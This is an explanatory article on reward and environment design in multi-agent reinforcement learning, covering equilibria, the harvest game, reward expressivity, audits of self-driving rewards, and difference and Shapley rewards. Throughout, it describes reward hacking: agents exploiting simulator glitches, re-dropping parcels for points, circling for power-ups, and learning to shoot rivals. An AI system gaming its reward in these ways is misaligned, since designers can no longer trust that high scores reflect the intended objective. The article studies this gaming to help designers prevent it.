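# Designing rewards and environments so that learning agents adopt the strategies their designer intends

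## Rewards, games and learned strategies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment. They may be robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction, players in a video game or, in more recent work, language models that share a task.

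A reward is a number given to an agent. The designer is the person or team that builds the environment and decides what earns reward and what the agents can do. Each agent learns its strategy during training by adapting to the rewards, the environment and the other agents, which are adapting at the same time. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agents to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. The designer can pursue it only by setting the rewards and rules, not by writing the strategies.

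### One agent and its optimum

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of environment states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

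Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent stands in a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to move right everywhere. Under this policy, the expected return V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. A similar calculation for the first cell gives about 0.86.

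A single agent in this model always has an optimum of this kind. Each state has one highest achievable expected return, some policy attains it from every state, and repeating the calculation converges on it. In practice, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, learners commonly converge on suboptimal policies, and a better optimiser can then change the behaviour abruptly. One simulated running robot began cartwheeling and scored so much higher than with its earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. The optimum is still well defined, so a designer can ask how far a trained agent is from it.

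### Several agents and an equilibrium

A Markov game, which game theorists also call a stochastic game, extends the model to several agents. Its parts are:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states for the environment they share;
- for each agent, a set of actions, with all agents choosing at the same moment;
- for each agent, observations, which may show it the whole state or only some of it;
- transition probabilities, which depend on the current state and on everyone's actions together;
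- for each agent, its own reward function;
- a discount factor and a starting state.

When some agent sees only part of the state, the game is called a partially observable stochastic game. The agents' reward functions may be identical, as in a team, or exact opposites, as in chess. When agents have separate owners or separate jobs, their reward functions are usually neither identical nor opposite.

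With several agents, there is no longer an optimal policy to aim for, except in the team case, where all agents share the same reward. Each agent's return depends on what the others do, so no policy is best regardless of theirs, and a joint policy (one policy for each agent) that is excellent for one agent may be poor for another. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) describes the target for one agent as a policy that maximises its reward, and the target for several as a distribution over their policies that forms some type of equilibrium.

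When the policies of all other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the others are part of the environment. A best response is any policy that is optimal in that process. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. Formally, Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return, πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies.

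Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note in their survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that such an equilibrium always exists in a Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, but that there may be more than one. The definition doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is a good outcome for the agents or the designer.

### The harvest game

In the simplest example, two agents pick from the same patch, and each decides once whether to restrain itself or take as much as it can. The first number in each cell is the row agent's reward.

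| | Co-player restrains | Co-player grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Grab | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the co-player restrains, an agent earns 3 by restraining and 5 by grabbing. If the co-player grabs, the agent earns 0 by restraining and 1 by grabbing. Grabbing is the better reply either way, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for the other agent. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to grab, which earns them 1 each, although mutual restraint would earn them 3 each. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either agent can gain 2 by switching to grabbing.

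These are the payoffs of the textbook prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when all act selfishly. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a designer who asks for "equilibrium" in this game is asking for the total of 2.

Repeating the game can make restraint the better choice, provided the agents can remember earlier rounds. Suppose the pair play the harvest game indefinitely and each follows the rule "restrain until the other grabs, then grab for ever". An agent that keeps to the rule earns 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − γ). One that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Restraint is worth at least as much as grabbing exactly when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and grabbing 6.5; at γ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and grabbing about 5.7. If the agents instead copy each other's last move,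 they punish a grab for only one round, so they need to be more patient, with γ at 2/3 or above.

The discount factor, which a designer may have chosen for unrelated reasons, can therefore determine whether restraint can be sustained. Even when it can, the agents may not learn it, because grabbing in every round is still an equilibrium at any discount factor. For patient agents with memory, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 each also belongs to some equilibrium. Agents whose policies ignore the past cannot punish grabbing, so mutual grabbing is their only equilibrium.

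### Why learning may reach neither

The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that training will reach it. The best-response argument held the other agents fixed, but in training all the agents learn at the same time, so each one improves against co-players that have changed by the time the improvement takes effect.

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. Garrido-Merchán started two copies of a standard learning rule fairly close to those odds. The rule shifts weight towards the actions that have brought the most reward so far. After 2,000 steps, the first player's chance of choosing rock had gone from 0.40 to 0.14, and the pair were much further from equilibrium than when they began. Their average return stayed at zero throughout, so a plot of reward would have looked like a run that had settled. The average of their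 play over the whole run does converge, but the final policies are not that average.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that smooth, memoryless learning rules cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium if each agent knows its own payoffs but not those of the others. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) went further and presented a game in which no learning dynamics of any kind converge to the Nash equilibria. But Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, observe that the proof relies on a game with a numerical coincidence in its payoffs and on a very demanding definition of convergence. Without both assumptions, convergent rules exist, the simplest of which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it.

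However, taking even one step requires knowing where the equilibrium is, and finding it is as hard as solving the game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this problem is general, so that if a rule with easily computed steps always converged, Nash equilibria would also be easy to compute. Most of the field's hardness results rest on the assumption that they are not. The conjecture is open, but after seventy years nobody has found a rule that agents can compute efficiently and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

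"In every game" is a strict standard, though. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, when games have many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomises in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. This is only partly reassuring, because designers do not draw their games at random. The harvest game needs no such theorem, because grabbing gives more reward whatever the co-player does. Two learners that merely find out which action gives more reward will end up grabbing, and the problem is that outcome rather than a failure to converge.

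### Three causes of a mismatch with intent

When trained agents behave in ways the designer did not intend, the cause may be the reward, the environment or the agents' adaptation to one another.

The designer may reward the wrong thing. For example, delivery robots that earn a point each time they set a parcel down at a door can learn to pick up the same parcel and set it down again.

The environment may permit something unforeseen. Robots earn a correct reward for getting crates past a wall, and learn to shove them through a corner where the simulator has forgotten that walls are solid. (Agents in a well-known hide-and-seek experiment found a glitch of this sort and rode on top of boxes into their opponents' shelter.)

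Agents may settle on a bad equilibrium even when the reward and the environment are both right. For example, two agents could lift a heavy crate together for a large shared reward, but if each has learned to fetch small boxes alone, neither gains by going to the crate by itself.

The reward record helps to distinguish these cases. In the first two, the agents score well while the intended objective suffers. In the carriers' case, the objective suffers and the agents score badly too, compared with what they could have earned. Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical version in which two agents always receive the same reward. They get 10 if both choose the first of three actions, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they get −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While a partner is still trying actions at random, the first action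 earns −3.3 on average, the second −4.7 and the third 1.3. Independent learners that follow those averages drift to the third action and stay there, earning 4 when they could have earned 10. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium a learning rule tends towards.

The harvest game does not fit neatly among these causes. Nothing in it is broken, and mutual grabbing is a bad equilibrium. But a single round has no better equilibrium, so patience or a different learning rule will not help, and a designer who wants restraint has to change the game. One could equally say that the reward was wrong from the start, since it penalizes neither agent for what it takes from the other.

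### Proxies and exploits

Agents train on a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended objective and is rarely identical to it. An exploit is a strategy that earns high reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment, in a way the designer did not intend. The parcel and wall examples are exploits, but the idle crate is not, because no agent there earns much reward. Goodhart's law, based on a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people or programs start optimising it. The standard example in reinforcement learning is a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

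Skalse and colleagues make the warning precise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher than the second on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is lower. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, even though it still leaves out the kitchen. But they prove that once policies may randomise freely, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. The definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful improvement exists, even if training would never find it. However, a designer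 cannot usually rule out that training will find it.

### The order of the designer's decisions

The designer first states the intended objective in a form that someone can check, because otherwise nobody can tell an exploit from a success. If the agents are a team, the designer must then divide the team's reward among them, and may add intermediate rewards where the final one is too rare to learn from. If the agents have separate interests, as in the harvest game, the designer can tax and pay them, or make each agent's reward depend on how well the others do. Some of this work can be automated by deriving rewards from demonstrations, by search or with a language model. The designer also chooses the environment, including what the agents can do, what they can see, and whom they meet in training. Before training starts, the designer tries to predict what the agents will exploit. Finally, the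 designer tests the agents against a measure of the intended objective that was not used in training or in choosing the reward, and if the result is bad, revises whichever earlier decision caused it.

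## Writing down the intended behaviour so that it can be checked

A designer usually starts from a sentence such as "harvest without exhausting the patch". Before anyone can compare agents with it, the designer has to say which behaviour would satisfy it, or at least which of two behaviours is better. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three forms that such a statement can take:

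- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set should earn more than every policy outside it.
- A ranking of policies. The designer might mark some as excellent, some as adequate and some as dangerous, and leave other pairs unranked.
- A ranking of trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. For example, the designer might want the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

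A ranking of policies carries more information than a single best policy. If the goal is only to reach a flag quickly, an agent that walks into a fire and an agent that never moves have both failed, and the goal doesn't specify which failure is worse. This matters because trained agents often fall short of the best policy.

### Goals that no single reward can express

The standard reward in reinforcement learning is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes goals that no Markov reward can express.

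Suppose an agent visits two patches in turn and either harvests each one or leaves it alone. The designer wants the agent to harvest exactly one patch and doesn't mind which. The agent earns a for harvesting the first patch and b for leaving it, then c for harvesting the second and d for leaving it, with any discount already included. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. Harvesting both patches earns a + c, and harvesting neither earns b + d.

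The returns of the acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. Each policy here produces one trajectory, so the same argument applies when the designer states the goal as a ranking.

The designer can avoid this problem by recording in the state what the agent did at the first patch, so that the reward at the second patch can depend on it. Another way is to use several rewards at once, although a standard learner maximises only a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies (policies that never randomise), some collection of Markov rewards can characterise it. Here, one reward could count the patches harvested and another the patches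 left alone, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least 1 on both.

When two agents act at the same moment, "exactly one of you harvests" is easy to express if the reward can depend on both actions, because the designer can reward the team when their actions differ. If the team's reward is the sum of separate rewards for each agent's own action, the patch argument applies again and the reward cannot express the goal.

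Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies differed, the fewer sets had a matching reward. Some failures are harmless, though. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case where two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so a designer has little reason to prefer one over the other.

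Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a goal in any of the three forms, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs an exact description of the environment. A goal may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Writing out the goal can be impractical too, since an environment with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, which is too many for a person to rank. In practice, designers write a proxy and hope that it ranks policies much as they would.

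### When a proxy cannot be hacked

How closely the proxy must match the true reward depends on which policies the agent could adopt. Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return.

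The cleaning robot shows why allowing randomised policies makes the condition so strict. When the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it never ranks two deterministic policies in the opposite order to the true reward, because the policy with the higher proxy score leads by at least one point and the kitchen is worth only one. With randomised policies, it can. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

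The general argument relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. When policies can vary continuously, each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. This still holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, and among nearly deterministic policies, because small changes are still available there.

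In a finite set, the policies are isolated points. If a designer gradually altered the true reward, any two policies would tie before their order reversed. At the first tie, the altered reward differs from the true one but does not reverse the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always has a useful unhackable proxy of this kind, provided that at least two of its policies differ in how often they take some action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy, so only one comparison has to be correct.

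*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a better definition would distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. A proxy may fail the condition only because some elaborate behaviour would score badly on it and very well on the true reward, even if the agent is unlikely to find that behaviour, as a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. In an experiment they cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. An imperfect proxy may therefore be safe in a given case, but the designer has to look at the agent's behaviour to find out.

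### Measuring the outcome for a group

When agents have separate rewards, no single return describes the whole group. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues therefore use four measures in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Let Rᵢ be agent i's undiscounted return, N the number of agents and T the number of steps in an episode.

- Efficiency is the total reward per step, (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T, averaged over episodes.
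- Equality is 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ). The part after the minus sign is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are free to act at a given step. In the game that Perolat and colleagues built, an agent can fire a beam that removes another from play for 25 steps.

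A single round of the harvest game has T = 1. If both agents restrain themselves, efficiency is 3 + 3 = 6 and equality is 1. If only one grabs, the returns are 5 and 0, so efficiency is 5. The differences add up to 10 because the formula counts each pair twice, so equality is 1 − 10/(2 × 2 × 5) = 0.5.

| Outcome | Returns | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 |
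| One grabs | 5, 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both grab | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two agents and no negative returns, the lowest possible equality is 0.5, which occurs when one agent has everything. Mutual grabbing is perfectly equal, so equality is of little use unless efficiency is measured too. Sustainability has a similar weakness, since a group that picked a single apple at the last moment would score very well.

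In the game that Perolat and colleagues studied, agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back once an area is bare. At first the agents wander at random and collect plenty. After about 900 episodes, they are quick enough to strip the orchard, and at the low point they gather less than half as many apples as they did at first. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recover and eventually pass their starting levels slightly, but peace declines steadily over the same period because the agents have learned to shoot one another. With fewer of them harvesting at any time, the apples can grow back.

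Measured by efficiency alone, this would look like a success. It is a success only if the designer accepts the shooting, and it is better for the designer to decide that before seeing the results.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail, usually writing to the researchers for missing information. Their eight sanity checks cover the problems below. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing one of the others is a warning.

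| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping: the reward pays for a driving style, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, without a guarantee that this leaves the goal intact | 13 of 19 clearly paid for style; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Wrong order: the reward ranks two trajectories differently from people | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong attitude to risk: the reward favours driving at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
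| Learnable loopholes: agents learn bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases; one subtle case |
| Missing attributes: the reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count given |
| Redundant attributes: the reward counts one outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design: the designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
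| Incomplete description of the learning problem | 9 of 10 |

For the order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine rewards, and the crashing car earned more than the parked one under seven of them. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less. Excluding that game leaves six of eight.

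The other two rewards failed the risk check. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned more than driving. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving still earned more at about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the team's rough estimate of the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. These figures depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, but only enormous errors in those assumptions would change the conclusion.

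### Testing a reward with hand-written trajectories

A designer can run the order check before training anything. It takes a few short descriptions of episodes, a person's ranking of them and some arithmetic. One of the rewards in the review came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It pays 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route driven at 60 km/h, the returns are:

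- reaching the destination: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003;
- staying parked: 0;
- crashing halfway while out of the lane: 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501.

People would rank the crash last, but this reward ranks it second. A collision penalty above 501 corrects the order but not how the reward weighs risk. The penalty would have to exceed 999 × 1,003 + 501, or about a million, for staying parked to score better than driving with a crash on one trip in 1,000. Most designers would not guess a number that large, so it's worth including a gamble among the trajectories.

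*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards and judged it impractical to check by hand for unintended incentives in a domain this complex. Since then, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have turned the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the designer computes which of each pair earns more. The score is

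(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only for the person. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) explains, it runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 when the reward reproduces every preference.

The CARLA reward ranks two of the three pairs as people do, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The formula gives every pair the same weight, so with many easy pairs a reward could score close to 1 and still rank the crash higher. In one study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score. That is encouraging, but the study was small and used a single test environment.

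With several agents, the score depends on whose reward the designer tests. Suppose the designer ranks the four outcomes of the harvest game by the total harvest. The sum of the two rewards then scores a perfect 1, although agents trained on their own rewards will end up grabbing. The row agent's reward alone orders three pairs of outcomes as the designer does and two the opposite way. The designer ranks the remaining pair as a tie, so the score is 1/√30, or about 0.18. In both pairs where the order is reversed, the outcomes differ only in the row agent's own choice. The designer should write down pairs like these first, because they show what each agent would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

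The same test works on a measure of success. Knox and colleagues consider measuring a taxi by the average share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though few passengers would consider them equally good.

### Keeping one measure out of training

A held-out measure is a measure of the intended objective that the designer uses neither to train the agents nor to select the reward. The designer needs one because the training reward can't be used to detect its own flaws. Under the CARLA reward, for example, a crash at the halfway point counts as half a success.

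Any measure that guides the choice of reward soon has the same problem. If a designer tries twenty rewards and keeps the one whose agents have the fewest collisions, that reward may have done best by luck, or because its agents avoid collisions in a way nobody wanted, such as refusing to turn left. Tuning a reward by trial and error can overfit it in this way. The collision count has then become part of the proxy, and the designer can't undo that by ignoring it later, so the measure used to check the behaviour has to be set aside at the start.

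The measure must also be able to reveal the failure that the designer fears. In the harvest game, equality is unsuitable because mutual grabbing scores 1, but efficiency works provided the designer computes it from the original payoffs. If the designer fines each agent 3 for grabbing and then adds up the agents' payoffs after the fines, the efficiency of mutual grabbing drops from 2 to −4, although the agents have taken as much from the patch as before. The designer should also set a pass mark in advance. For two agents meant to share a patch, that might be an average total harvest of at least 5.5 per round, which neither mutual grabbing nor one-sided grabbing can reach.

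## Dividing reward among the members of a team

When all the agents share one goal, the designer can score the team as a whole, for example by the number of sites it inspects. But each agent learns from its own reward, so the designer has to decide how much each one receives when the team does well. This raises the problem of credit assignment, working out which agent or action was responsible for a reward.

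The designer could give every agent the team's full score, reward each agent for its own work, or reward each agent for the difference it makes to the team's score. The last option is called a difference reward.

### Alignment and learnability

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer compare such rewards by two criteria they introduced in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999).

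- Alignment: if one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward rises exactly when the team's score rises. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this property "factored".
- Learnability: an agent's reward depends mainly on its own actions, so the agent can detect its own effect. The measure is a ratio, namely how much the reward changes when the agent acts differently, divided by how much it changes when the others do.

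A shared team reward is always aligned, because each agent's reward is the team's score, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. Suppose 101 agents each add either 0 or 1 to the score, and 100 of them choose at random with equal odds. Their choices give the score a standard deviation of 5, while the remaining agent can change it by only 1. That agent needs about 200 trials of each action to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of half the true difference. If its reward were only its own contribution, one trial of each would be enough.

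In *A Survey of Collectives*, Tumer and Wolpert compare the shared reward to stock options. Options give employees a reason to want the company to do well, but they usually work better in small companies, because in a large one an employee can hardly tell how their own work affects the share price.

Rewarding each agent for its own work has the opposite weakness. The agent can easily learn which actions earn reward, but those actions may not help the team.

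### The difference reward

Let z be the joint action, z₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i, and G the team's score. Agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where cᵢ is a fixed default action, often doing nothing. The second term is the score the team would have had without agent i's contribution.

This reward is aligned because when one agent switches actions, its reward and the team's score change by the same amount. If agent i switches while the others keep their actions, the joint action changes from z to z′. The second term depends only on the others' actions and the fixed default, so it cancels, leaving Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z). Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, point out that the designer can subtract any quantity from the team's score and keep the alignment, as long as that quantity does not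 depend on the agent's own action.

The subtraction also tends to make the reward easier for the agent to learn from. It leaves the agent's own effect untouched, and *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains that it should remove much of the variation that the other agents cause.

For example, a team might earn 10 points for each distinct site it covers. Agents 1 and 2 stand at site A and agent 3 stands at site B, so the team scores 20. Without agent 1, agent 2 would still cover A, so agent 1's difference reward is 20 − 20 = 0. Without agent 3, nobody would cover B, so agent 3's difference reward is 20 − 10 = 10. If agent 1 moves to site C, the team's score and agent 1's difference reward both rise by 10.

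Suppose the designer instead gives each agent a reward of 10 for standing at any site. Agent 1 gets 10 at A and would get 10 at C, so it has no reason to move. If moving carries any penalty, it will stay at A.

| Agent 1's reward | At A with agent 2 | At C alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team score | 20 | 30 |
| 10 for standing at any site | 10 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 10 |

Suppose one owner runs both agents in the harvest game and wants the largest total harvest. The team's score is 6 when both restrain, 5 when one grabs and 2 when both grab. The game has no outcome for an absent agent, so the designer might take restraint as the default. An agent that restrains then always earns 0. One that grabs earns 5 − 6 = −1 if its co-player restrains and 2 − 5 = −3 if its co-player grabs, so restraint is now the better choice whatever the co-player does. This works because the agents share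 an owner; agents with separate owners would need some other reason to accept such a reward.

"Aligned" here means aligned with the team's score, so a difference reward does not correct a score that is a poor proxy for what the designer wants.

### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer tested these rewards on a problem in which 60 agents choose which nights of the week to visit a bar. In the simplest version, each agent goes once a week, and a night with y visitors produces a total enjoyment of y × e^(−y/3), which is highest with three visitors. Enjoyment over the whole week is highest when six nights have three visitors each and the other 42 agents all go on the seventh. The weekly total is then about 6.6, compared with 3.5 if the agents spread themselves evenly.

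If each agent earned its own enjoyment, e^(−y/3), anyone on the crowded night would gain by moving to a quiet one. The agents would keep moving until they were spread evenly, with eight or nine on every night. Under a difference reward with staying at home as the default, an agent that joins three others reduces that night's total enjoyment from 1.10 to 1.05, so it earns −0.05. If it stays in the crowd, it earns almost exactly zero, which is more. The 42 agents therefore stay on the crowded night, which is best for the team.

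Wolpert and Tumer ran six versions of the problem, with agents attending between one and six nights a week, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The shared team reward did poorly in all six, although it is perfectly aligned. The difference reward with staying at home as the default did much better, though its performance dropped slightly when agents attended more nights. It also required less information. In the one-night version, calculating an agent's reward required only the number of others who came on the same night.

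The choice of default strongly affected performance. When Wolpert and Tumer changed the default from staying at home to attending every night, performance was poor in the versions where agents attended only a few nights. The best default was an average week, with a fraction of a visit on every night. The default is only used in a formula, so it doesn't have to be something an agent could actually do.

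In theory, the ideal reward of this kind subtracts the score the team could expect if the agent chose its action in its usual way. Wolpert and Lawson explain that this is difficult to use because the agent's usual way of choosing changes once it starts learning from the new reward, so the amount subtracted is out of date.

### Limits of the difference reward

According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, no reward can in general be both aligned and perfectly learnable for every agent. The site example shows why. When agent 1 leaves A, agent 2's difference reward rises from 0 to 10 because agent 2 is now the only agent there. Agent 2 did not cause the increase and may not be able to tell from its own observations why it happened.

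A difference reward also does not move a team out of a bad equilibrium. It ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team's score does, so every equilibrium under the shared reward remains one under the difference reward. The two agents that fetch small boxes instead of lifting the heavy crate would still have no reason to change.

Tasks that need several agents at once cause a related problem. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues, in *Learning in Complex Domains*, studied simulated rovers that score for a site only when three of them observe it at the same time. The first and second rovers to arrive leave the team's score at zero, so their difference rewards are zero too, and no rover is rewarded until three happen to meet at a site. When the third arrives, removing any one of them would lose the site's value, so each earns that value in full.

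Klinkhammer and colleagues therefore trained separate policies for simpler tasks, such as approaching a site or staying near other rovers. During the mission, each rover follows the policy whose reward is best aligned with the team's score in its current situation. Alignment here means how often the two rewards change in the same direction across pairs of possible actions. The reward for approaching another rover is well aligned if that rover is already at a site, and useless if it is far from any site. This measure treats alignment as a matter of degree that can vary between states, which is often more realistic than asking whether a reward is aligned everywhere.

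### Shapley credit and the cost of counterfactuals

Difference rewards usually don't add up to the team's score. When agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 is at B, the team earns 20, but the agents' difference rewards are 0, 0 and 10. Agents 1 and 2 each get nothing because the other would have covered A, although the team would have earned 10 less if both had been absent.

Shapley credit, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the whole score among the agents. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Agent 1 adds 10 in the half of the orders where it joins before agent 2 and nothing in the other half, so its value is 5. Agent 2's value is also 5 and agent 3's is 10, which makes 20 in total.

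A reward based on Shapley values looks fairer but need not be aligned. Suppose agent 2 is at site A, which is worth 10, and agent 1 can either join it there or go to a new site worth 4. Agent 1's Shapley value is 5 at A and 4 at the new site, so it prefers A, although going to the new site would raise the team's score from 10 to 14. Its difference reward would be 0 at A and 4 at the new site, so under that reward it would prefer the new site. A designer who wants to report how much each agent contributed may prefer Shapley values, but as a training reward they can encourage agents to crowd around whatever is already valuable.

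Both methods need counterfactuals, which are estimates of what would have happened if some agents had acted differently or been absent. The difference reward needs only one counterfactual per agent. The exact Shapley value requires the team's score for every subset of agents, or 8 subsets for three agents and about a million for twenty.

Even one counterfactual can take a lot of computation. In the site example the designer only has to recount the sites, but in a longer episode an agent's first move may affect everything that follows, including what the others do. The designer may then have to simulate the episode again with that agent's move replaced. Deleting the agent from the record instead is unsafe, because the other agents' recorded moves may be reactions to what it did. The subtracted term would then depend on the agent's action, and the argument for alignment would fail.

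When the system's state changes according to linear equations, Wolpert and Lawson avoid re-running the system by calculating the counterfactual outcome directly from the observed one. In simulations with 50 agents, the resulting rewards outperformed the shared team reward, even when the agents could observe only part of the system and the team reward was based on all of it.

### When imperfectly aligned rewards do better

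Wolpert and Lawson also tried rewards that were not fully aligned but gave each agent a clearer signal of its own effect. In their experiments, these consistently did better than the aligned rewards, because alignment only guarantees that an agent helps the team if it raises its own reward. This guarantee is of little use when the reward is too noisy for the agent to learn from.

*Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, a University of Michigan study by Liu, Singh and colleagues, found something similar with agents that could plan only a few steps ahead. Two agents in a small grid world gather food and repair a shelter. The team earns 1 for each piece of food and loses 1 for every time step the shelter is broken. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and food appears at the end of one of five corridors, so the team does best if one agent stays at the shelter and the other gathers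 food.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to reward a team of two agents: giving both the team's reward alone, adding the same learned bonus for both, or adding a separate learned bonus for each. The bonus rewarded an agent for going to places it had not visited recently, or discouraged exploring when it was negative. During the run, a learning algorithm adjusted the size of the bonus to improve the team's score.

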